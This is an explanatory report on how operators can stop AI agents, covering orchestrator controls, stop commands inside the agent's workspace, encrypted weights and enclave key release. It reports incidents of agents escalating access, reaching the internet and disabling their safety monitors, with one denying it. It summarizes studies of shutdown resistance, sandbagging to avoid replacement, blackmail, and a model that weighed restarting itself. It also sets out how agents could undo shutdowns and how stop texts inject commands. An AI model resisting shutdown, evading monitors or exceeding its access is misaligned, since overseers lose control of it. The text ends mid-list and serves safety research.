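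Paging staff also doesn't shut down a run. Responders let the run continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Under OpenAI's new rule, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Responders to a severe alert then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because responders were unsure.

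If both steps take their full time, the pause comes an hour after detection. That would still have been a large improvement on what happened on July 19. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe and paged staff at once, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time, somewhat like a dead-man's switch. The company's stated long-term goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses to lesser problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reports that OpenAI described this work in a letter to two members of Congress on September 2. At that point, people still decided whether to shut down a run.

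An incident on September 20, also a Sunday, showed how far practice could fall short of the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in a training run reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The delay came between the acknowledgment and the actuator, and an autonomous shutdown would rely completely on that part of the system.

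OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training that model.

### Speed against false alarms

The case for automatic shutdown is that agents work faster than a committee can meet. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and on July 19 a few hours were enough.

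The case against automatic shutdown is that false alarms would stop harmless jobs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. When dangerous jobs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company runs 20,000 jobs a day, one of them dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless jobs. It will get about 20 false alarms a day and at most one real one. Automatic shutdown would stop every flagged job. If people checked the alerts instead and took the full 30 minutes for each, the work could take more than ten hours a day, and after a week of false alarms they might start clearing alerts too quickly.

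OpenAI's accounts of the 30-minute rule don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how close the company is to being able to remove people from the decision. After a false alarm, a pause that saves the run's state causes some idle time, and staff can resume the job once they have cleared the alert, whereas ending a long training run without a recent checkpoint could destroy days of work. It therefore seems reasonable to automate the pause well before automating anything harder to reverse, and to accept quite a few false alarms in return.

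Saving the state doesn't help with every job. An agent stopped halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse condition than if it had finished or never started.

Even an immediate automatic response can come after the harm. OpenAI warns customers that its monitoring runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern.

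Time limits avoid part of the problem because an orchestrator can end a job after a fixed period without needing a monitor to judge its behavior. In the July evaluations, the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the unauthorized communication. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products permit, to measure their full ability. It later found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. A shorter limit might have ended many of these runs before they caused trouble, but it would have made the test less informative.

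Closer monitoring also uses extra computing power while it runs. Forlini reports that OpenAI expected its new security controls to add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training.

### Perceive, influence, route around

An agent that can read the cluster's records could detect a shutdown in progress by seeing the desired number of replicas fall or other replicas listed as "Terminating". An agent confined to its own container might see neither. The Kubernetes documentation describes the controls for administrators and doesn't cover what a confined model could infer. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear whether the July agents knew that responders had begun to end their runs.

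Whether an agent can influence the shutdown depends almost entirely on its rights in the orchestrator. It can't change the desired state if it has none. Administrator rights let it do whatever the staff can, so if staff set the desired number of replicas to zero, the agent can set it back to ten. The controller will then create ten replicas, because the agent's account has permission to make that change. An agent that can edit its own stop script can interfere with its shutdown in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

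The trigger for a shutdown can be as exposed to tampering as the actuator that carries it out. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents were found in October 2026 to have weakened the company's safety monitoring during coding tasks, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

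If an operator stops a single process, the controller replaces it without the agent having to do anything. Setting the desired number of replicas to zero prevents this, but only for that set of replicas. Other clusters, including those at other companies, have their own desired state. During the July incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, none of which OpenAI's orchestrator could control. OpenAI could stop the models because they were still running on its own machines, but it needed Hugging Face's cooperation to remove what they had left on those servers.

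### A control plane with separate administrators

A separately administered control plane keeps the accounts that can stop a cluster in a different system from the one that runs the agents' jobs. An agent with administrator rights inside the cluster would have no power over this outer system. If the agent kept restoring its replicas, staff could use the outer system to disconnect the cluster's network or remove its machines. With the machines gone, the controller would keep trying to create ten replicas but would have nowhere to run them.

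Ordinary installations already contain some of the parts needed to stop jobs from outside the cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a controller that adds machines to a cluster needs something outside the cluster to supply them. Controllers can also run outside the cluster they manage. Keeping the shutdown controller outside would also help in an accidental lockout like OpenAI's in December 2024.

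An outer control plane needs its own machines, its own accounts and secrets, stored where no job in the cluster can read them, and preferably its own staff. On July 19 the agents also obtained credentials for the cloud service that manages identities and access, and they created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment, outside the cluster where they had started. An outer control plane that accepted those credentials would have been compromised along with the inner one.

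OpenAI's plan places one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the cluster. OpenAI is also adding measures to stop a job from changing its own boundaries, and it calls for independent safeguards that an attacker would have to defeat together. It is unclear from the plan whether the new tools for halting evaluations will have separate administrators.

A separate outer system would be somewhat less precise. It controls machines and networks and may not be able to tell one job from another, so using it could stop harmless work on the same machines. Staff would therefore normally use the cluster's own controls to end a single run, and turn to the outer system when they could no longer trust those controls. On July 19, staff lost the ability to trust the cluster's controls before they had stopped anything.

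## Stop commands inside the agent's own workspace

A stop command in the agent's own workspace can be an instruction in the prompt, a script in the agent's file system, or text the agent reads on a web page or in a file. The agent may be able to interfere with such a command using only the access it has for its ordinary work, whereas it would need administrator rights over the cluster to interfere with a shutdown from the orchestration layer.

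An instruction to stop works only if the agent reads it and complies. A shutdown script needs no cooperation once it runs, but an agent that can edit the files around the script can often edit the script too. In both cases, the agent controls part of its own off-switch. A controller outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent runs, ends the process whether or not the model has read anything.

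An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected her email to an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that people run on their own computers. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent tried to delete emails although Yue had told it to ask first. She sent three orders to stop in consecutive minutes, but the agent kept working until she ended it from the computer it was running on. In a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explains that her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, which removed her original instruction. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after she ordered it to stop.

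### Palisade's shutdown script

The best-known experiments on this placement come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, describes the setup in a write-up of a later replication. A model working at a command line in a sandbox has to solve a short series of arithmetic problems, requesting each one with a command. After a few problems, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down. The model can let the shutdown script run and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the script and continue.

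Palisade published its first results in May 2025, from 100 runs per model. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. With an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, the Google and Anthropic models never resisted, but some OpenAI models still did.

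A fuller study followed in September, with thirteen models and 1,000 runs per condition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of arguments that shutdown resistance could lead to catastrophe, summarizes the results. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Including that instruction in the user's message cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the instruction added that shutdown mattered more than the current task, and fell to 2 percent only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

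Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. But BlueDot notes that Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4 percent of runs with the instruction in the system prompt. This is awkward for operators, since a company would naturally put a rule about shutdown there.

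### Replications and current models

BlueDot's replication was a one-week student project on o4-mini. With Palisade's original wording, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, which is compatible with Palisade's figure given the small sample. With clearer wording that put shutdown first, it didn't resist in any of another 100 runs, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. In February 2026, Palisade Research also reported that a robot controlled by a language model resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the behavior without eliminating it.

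Those experiments mostly used models that are now more than a year old. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a stop request into recordings of agents at work and observed what each model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a controller to check the request's digital signature. Continuing to work counted as non-compliance. The 63,000 tests covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording.

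Overall non-compliance was low, at 0.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they hid a stop request in data the agent read during its task, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench tasks.

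| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
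| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that stops readily for its operator also tends to stop for a stranger if it can't check who sent the request. Fable 5 rarely obeyed a planted request, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. The signature check eliminated this non-compliance for Fable 5 and reduced it for every other model in the table except DeepSeek.

When agents ignored a request without the check, they continued the task without refusing in 77 percent of cases. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

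*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in a different kind of test. A simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand over to a replacement or give up some of its access. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 percent of the cases where agents did so, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

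Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.1 percent in the table above but 64 percent here. Differences in study design help explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues count mild protest as self-preservation, and most of their scenarios combine several pressures, such as permanent deletion and nobody checking the result. They also leave the shutdown decision to the agent, whereas Biyani and colleagues order it to stop. A company that lets an agent decide when to shut itself down should therefore expect more resistance than one that tells it to stop.

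### Unfinished work, unclear orders or self-preservation

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why an agent might resist a stop command. The agent may be trying to finish its task, it may not understand which instruction takes priority, or it may be protecting itself. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behavior changes.

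Palisade's setup may have confused the model, which had to request another problem to be shut down. Thorstad describes a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, who told three leading models that shutdown took priority and how to comply with it. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there when they added that a more capable system would replace the model, which is hard to reconcile with self-preservation as the cause of Palisade's results.

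Confusion doesn't explain all the non-compliance in the newer tests. On the real developer conversations, the plainest order to stop had the highest non-compliance rate, at 2.7 percent overall and 18.2 percent for Qwen. About 61 percent of all non-compliant responses on those conversations came after the controller had confirmed the signature. These were only about 175 of 21,000 tests, but in each one the agent continued even though it had confirmation that the request was genuine.

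Some agents gave unfinished work as the reason for not complying with a stop command. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't submitted a completed fix. In another, it treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry. Agents prioritized the task in 12 percent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22 percent on Terminal-Bench and 26 percent on SWE-chat. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

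Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but differ in whether the agent itself faces the consequences. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 percent when it would not. When agents labeled data for a lie detector, they mislabeled deceptive examples in 21 percent of episodes if the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7 percent if it would monitor another agent or a human employee. An unclear order or an unfinished task can't easily explain these differences.

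Other paired comparisons suggest the opposite. Agents asked to uninstall themselves resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when their memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents opposed a budget cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agent.

Palisade's original results therefore look mostly like a mixture of task completion and unclear priorities, while the 2026 pairs are good evidence that some agents also act on consequences for themselves. The right remedy depends on the motive. Threatening agents with restriction instead of permanent deletion cut the share of episodes in which they blocked the outcome from 24 to 12 percent, but didn't reduce the cases in which they cited the task. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent helped in those cases.

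An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its work may still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results in which having an objective gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct. If an agent disables a shutdown script just to finish some arithmetic, the operator's stop command still fails.

### Are the tests too artificial?

Critics object that these tests involve no real shutdown and that a model may treat the threat as part of a puzzle. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which continuing would have caused no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about how an agent would respond to a stop command when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

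The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that AI companies "generally don't want their models misbehaving like this, even in contrived scenarios." That is true, but it doesn't show how often the behavior would occur in real use.

The newer studies address that question more directly. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The benchmark recordings scored above 0.94 out of 1 once they contained a stop request. The real developer conversations scored 0.79, about the same as a reference set of genuine transcripts. Some agents ignored stop requests in those conversations too. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68 to 60 percent.

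Artificial tests can also understate a problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail to avoid replacement. The model used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant had read in a Slack conversation that its instance would be shut down for a system update. The model considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new environment. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not regard this as misalignment, but warned that a model that prepares for shutdown could make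 other incidents worse. The model learned of the shutdown from the kind of workplace chat that many companies would let an assistant read.

### Halting someone else's agent

All of these tests involve an operator stopping its own agent. KILLBENCH, the benchmark from *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tests whether an outsider can stop an agent that someone else is using to do harm. The paper distinguishes internal from external kill switches. An internal one changes the agent itself, for example by training the model to accept shutdown or by editing its system prompt, and requires privileged access. An external one works only through the agent's inputs, so the owner of a website could use one against any agent that visits. An external kill switch is still text in the agent's workspace, because "external" here means outside the model.

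The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning sites for security flaws. They placed a stop text on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent halted. They compared four kinds of text: a handwritten command, a legal warning, a string of characters optimized against one model, and AutoGuard, which an automated search had refined against a panel of other models.

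AutoGuard and the handwritten command did best, halting 47 and 46 percent of agents on average. The legal warning halted 23 percent and the optimized string 4 percent. These figures leave out agents that refused the task before they reached the text. The averages conceal large differences between models, as AutoGuard's results show:

| Model | Text-only agent | Agent told in advance to ignore stop texts | Agent that also sees images |
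|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 74% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 19% | 91% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48% | 13% | 65% |
| Gemma4-31B | 22% | 1% | 26% |

AutoGuard also halted 39 percent of agents running on a version of Qwen without its safety training, while the legal warning halted almost none of them.

The GPT-5.2 results call for some caution because that model abandoned 62 percent of the harmful tasks even without stop text. But in the text-only trials with AutoGuard, its reasoning cited the text in 90 percent of the halts, so the text probably caused most of them.

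The middle column matters most for deliberate misuse, because anyone running a malicious agent can tell it to ignore stop texts. The percentages are upper limits, because every agent that reached the second page saw the text, whereas a real agent might never open that page or might drop the text while processing it. The researchers ran each combination only once.

The stop texts also blocked harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79 percent of a set of legitimate tasks with no stop text, 22 percent with AutoGuard and less than 1 percent with the handwritten command. A site owner could reduce this problem by putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings or bulk downloads, but on those pages it would still stop a customer's assistant as readily as a thief's.

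This kind of switch also relies on a weakness that developers are trying to remove. An agent that obeys a stop command on a web page is following instructions from a stranger, which is how attackers hijack agents. As models get better at ignoring such instructions, website owners will lose this way of stopping them. A signature check lets a company's own agents recognize its orders, but it doesn't let a website stop an agent whose operator is hostile.

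### Mechanisms the agent can't reach

A stop request works only if the agent notices it, and even then the agent can ignore it and keep working. If the stop command is a script, the agent can disable it if its permissions let it change the file. In the experiments, current models usually complied when an order was clear and they could verify it, but not always. A stop command in the workspace is therefore useful for ordinary interruptions, in which the agent can save its work, but inadequate as the only safeguard.

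One comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it helps to schedule the final step in advance instead of relying on the agent to carry it out. Agents blocked the outcome in about 24 percent of episodes when they had to carry out the step themselves, and in below 18 percent when it was scheduled to happen unless they interfered. However, agents objected or interfered slightly more often when the step was scheduled, and they could still cancel it with their tools.

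None of these studies tested a circuit breaker, a BMC or a controller with separate administrators, so their rates don't measure how often an agent would try to defeat one of those or whether it would succeed. A model that sabotages a script in nine runs out of ten may have no access to the breaker. Biyani and colleagues also point out that even an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score on their test.

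An operator can combine the two placements. The operator first sends the agent a signed request to stop and gives it a short time to save its work. An outside controller then ends the process, regardless of how the agent replies.

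## Disabling the model weights

After an outside controller ends an agent's process, the model's weights are still in storage, and anyone who can read them can start the model again. Operators can prevent a restart by acting on the weights. People use the word "shutdown" for four different acts at this layer:

| Act | What changes | Copies already running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting every copy | The stored files are gone | Keep running | Train the model again |
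| Quarantining the files | Ordinary accounts and jobs can't read the files | Keep running | Restore access |
| Withholding the decryption key | The files stay in place but are unreadable | Keep running | Release the key |
| Training the model to stop when told | The weights themselves | Keep the old behavior until staff replace them | Go back to the earlier weights |

Deleting the weights, quarantining them or withholding their key keeps a machine from loading them, regardless of how the model behaves. Training works only if the model then behaves as its developers intended.

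### Why deleting the files doesn't stop the model

A server runs a model from a copy in its accelerators' memory and needs the stored file only when it loads the model again. If a company serves a model from 50 servers and deletes every stored copy of the file, including backups, all 50 servers will keep answering requests. A server that later crashes can't reload the model, but the others will keep running. To stop the service right away, staff also have to end the processes or power off the servers, which clears their memory.

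Finding every copy of the weights is harder. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, mentions two that are easy to overlook: insecure backups, and the unencrypted original that training leaves in the developer's storage. According to the guide, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

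Staff can quarantine the model weights by moving the files or changing their permissions so that ordinary accounts and jobs can't read them, as OpenAI did during its July 2026 response. Quarantine is quicker than searching for every copy, staff can reverse it, and investigators can still study the model. But any administrator who can impose a quarantine can also lift it, and so can an intruder or an agent that has obtained the administrator's account.

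### How an enclave gets the key

Withholding a key works only if the weights are encrypted wherever they are stored and the operator controls when a machine may decrypt them. Enclaves, regions of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or alter, make this control possible. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, but newer ones can hold an entire virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. NVIDIA's accelerators extend the protected region to the GPU. On its Blackwell chips, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, which protects the weights as they move between chips (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

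NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the key on a key server, and lists the hardware and software that may receive it.
2. The company that runs the machines starts an enclave with the approved software and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. A verifier sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware answers with a signed attestation that includes the number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
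4. The verifier compares the attestation with the developer's list.
5. If they match, the key server encrypts the key in a way that only this enclave can undo, and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them into protected memory.

The company that owns the machine never sees the key or the readable weights. It can copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without another release of the key.

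### Refusing the next release

To shut the model down, the developer changes the list so that the key server refuses every request. Like deleting the files, this has no immediate effect on the 50 servers in the earlier example, because each already has the weights in memory. If routine maintenance restarts every server once in 30 days, spread evenly, about 38 of the 50 will still be running the model a week later. Staff can stop it on those servers in minutes by power-cycling them through their BMCs, and they will be unable to load the model again.

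A sealed TPM key works in a similar way, but each machine holds its own key. A key server lets the developer refuse the key to all the machines at once, including machines in a customer's building that the developer can't switch off.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. If staff make the connection by hand, each restart needs a fresh decision to allow it. Recovery from ordinary faults is also slower. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists an unavailable key server alongside a deliberate refusal, and in both cases the enclave gets no key. If a power failure stops the model while the key server is broken, the model will therefore stay down even though nobody decided to shut it down.

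The list of approved software needs upkeep too. When a company retires an enclave program, it has to revoke that program's access to the key. If it retired the program because of a security flaw and forgets this step, an intruder could obtain the readable weights.

### Who holds the key

The easiest option is for a developer to rent a key service from the cloud company that runs its servers. But then an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account can change the rules and decrypt the weights. A separate key server avoids this risk but is difficult to build securely.

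The developer can also put the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on securing weights as effectively requiring this for the most dangerous models. This arrangement protects best against theft, but it complicates shutdown. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key server would have to stay on and hold the key in working memory. Cutting the power would then erase the key. Unless another enclave held a copy of the key, every encrypted copy of the weights would become permanently unreadable, even if the operator had only meant to pause the model.

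Destroying the encryption key is an attractive way to delete a model because it also makes forgotten encrypted backups unreadable, but it doesn't affect unencrypted copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that thieves may store encrypted weights in the hope of decrypting them years later, after stealing the key or after an advance in code-breaking.

### What companies run in 2026

Confidential inference, which means running a model inside an enclave, is now a commercial product. Apple uses hardware attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service. Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses an Intel service to check the attestation (Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*). NVIDIA's design for running AI software in enclaves is now generally available and supports its H100 and H200 accelerators (NVIDIA's *Release Notes*).

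Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that the protection slows most language-model queries by less than 7 percent on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The slowdown approaches zero for larger models and longer texts.

Companies sell these systems to protect confidential information. Cohere's product is meant to prevent anyone involved in running the service from reading a customer's prompts or the model's replies (Cohere's *Security Model*). NVIDIA's design is also meant to let developers place proprietary models on customers' machines without revealing the weights. A developer who did this could stop issuing keys if the model turned out to be dangerous, but a customer who left the machine on could keep using the model. Software inside the enclave could prevent this by requesting renewed permission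 every few hours and erasing the weights if none arrived. This would be a dead-man's switch like offline licensing, but it would apply to one model instead of the whole chip.

### Secrecy without availability

An enclave protects the secrecy and integrity of its contents but doesn't guarantee that they will keep running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that whoever operates the machine can still power it off, block its network connection or refuse to start the enclave, and that confidential computing "isn't a defense against denial of service."

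The owner of a data center can still shut down an AI system inside an enclave with the breaker, the BMC or the orchestrator, without reading the weights. But the owner can't look inside, because an enclave turns off debugging and tracing tools. A responder who wants to know what a model is doing has to rely on whatever records the approved software releases. As with a TPM, a model that misbehaves on approved software will pass the check.

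The missing guarantee is a problem when the off-switch is inside the enclave. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an enclave can reach the outside world only through programs on the host machine. If a developer's stop order has to pass through those programs, a hostile customer, or an agent that has taken over the host, can discard it. The enclave will then keep running because it cannot detect that the developer sent an order.

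A monitor in its own enclave has the same weakness. Nobody on the host can rewrite it, but anyone who controls the host's power can turn it off. If the monitor's job is to raise an alarm, turning it off prevents the alarm. A dead-man's switch is safer, because the model's servers halt when the monitor stops signaling. An attacker who cuts off this monitor's power or incoming messages also shuts down the model, which may be a nuisance but isn't dangerous in the same way.

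### Three physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on enclaves. WireTap and Battering RAM work against machines with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also works against newer machines and the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD.

TEE.fail exposed the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that attackers could use these keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without an enclave. A key server checks a machine's attestation before sending it the key that decrypts the weights, so a forged attestation could cause the server to send that key to an unprotected machine. Whoever controls the machine could then keep the decrypted weights, and withholding the key later would have no effect.

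Intel and AMD both published advisories on TEE.fail, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel (2025) kept its earlier position that its enclaves aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's guide also lists physical attacks as outside the scope of its design.

The risk of a physical attack depends on who has the machine. In a developer's own guarded data center, an attacker would have to get into the building, and a model running as software can't physically tamper with the hardware. If the machine is on a customer's premises, the customer is a possible attacker and already has physical access. The RAND report calls for enclaves that protect the most dangerous models against physical attacks. An enclave whose threat model excludes such attacks seems unlikely to meet that standard without guards and locks around it, so a developer who expects to withdraw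 a dangerous model later probably shouldn't put it on other people's hardware.

### Open weights and runaway copies

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the complete file in readable form. The model runs without a key, a gateway or contact with its developer, so the developer has no way to send it a shutdown signal. Changing the license may make further use illegal, but it doesn't alter the file. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 percent of them delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can distribute more copies.

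Barnett and colleagues therefore put most of the effort before release. They graded the available measures by technological readiness in 2025. A measure rated "high" has no technological hurdles left, one rated "medium" needs significant effort, and one rated "low" has no working prototype or has important parts that researchers have yet to define.

| Measure | Effect on copies | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
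| Limiting open release | Fewer people ever hold the file | High |
| Structured access | A limited set of users reach the model without receiving its weights | High |
| Securing the weights | Theft becomes harder | Medium |
| Hardware-specific models | A leaked file won't easily run on other machines | Low |
| Models that resist fine-tuning | Holders can't easily train in new dangerous abilities | Low |

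Only hardware-specific models would still limit where a leaked weights file can run. The measures that were ready in 2025 all have to be in place before a leak, and they have no effect on a model that is already public.

Barnett and colleagues also consider how authorities might halt an AI system that is spreading on its own. They would first have to find the machines it runs on, for example through its network addresses or through tools that recognize AI-written text. If the system has reached only a few data centers, people can switch those off fairly easily. If it is running on many home computers or a scattered network of hijacked ones, locating the copies could be "very difficult or effectively impossible."

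To slow the spread, they suggest stricter identity checks at services such a system might use, including cloud computing, banking and online job platforms. Authorities could also look for exploitable software flaws in advance and urge the public not to help the system. As last resorts, they list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and spreading cyber weapons. They offer these as subjects for research and say it is unclear whether any would work. A grid shutdown would hit households hardest, while data centers with full fuel tanks would keep running for days.

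The July 2026 incident didn't reach this stage because the models stayed on OpenAI's machines. Smaller models may need less room, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* links to experiments suggesting that small AI models may be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as televisions and smart ovens within months.

### A model's access to its own weights

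It isn't clear from public sources whether a model could detect that someone had quarantined its files or that a key server was refusing requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave. The model runs inside the enclave, and the guide doesn't treat it as an adversary.

Anyone allowed to edit the key server's rules can in effect decrypt the weights, so an agent with an administrator's credentials could reverse the server's refusal to release the decryption key. This is a realistic worry after July 2026, so no agent's job should give it access to the key server's credentials or to those of an outer control plane.

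An agent could bypass all three file controls if it had already placed an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. An encrypted copy wouldn't help it without the key, which is a good reason to keep weights encrypted even inside a company that trusts its staff.

### Training a model to accept shutdown

Developers would have less need to guard the weight files if they could rely on the model to stop. The usual reason for doubting this is that almost any goal gives a system an incentive to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, a machine "can't fetch the coffee" if it's dead.

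Thorstad questions how widely this argument applies. An agent may have many goals, and even if survival helps with one of them, it may not help with the whole set. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, so an agent that ordinarily avoids shutdown might not do so when staying on would cause a catastrophe. This weakens the claim that nearly every capable system will resist shutdown. But operators can't rely much on this objection, because current models sometimes resist shutdown for the sake of trivial tasks.

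The usual remedy is to train a model to comply when people ask it to stop. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that this works only if people can judge when to ask and then do so. They may fail to recognize that a system is dangerous, or may not want to give up what it earns them.

### An AI that wants to be turned off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, which avoids relying on human judgment. Developers might be able to train this goal with reinforcement learning. The AI would have less reason to gather power, and if it managed to shut itself down, that would warn people that it had dangerous abilities.

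An AI whose only goal was to be shut down would be useless if it succeeded at once, so Conitzer adds a second goal and two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI's primary goal is still to be shut down, but if it can't achieve that, it should be helpful. The designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak and the outer one as strong as they can, and they put a shutdown button between the two. A weak AI stays in the inner sandbox and does its job, while a dangerously strong one gets out and presses the button. Any ability that would worry the designers should offer a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear unrestricted internet access, they set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it. If they fear manipulation, they let the AI out for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which is easier than manipulating someone.

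Conitzer sketches what a proof of safety would have to assume. The paper describes an AI by a list of its abilities, but a single number is enough to show the idea. Say that an AI becomes dangerous at 10 and can leave the inner sandbox at 7. Four things must then hold:

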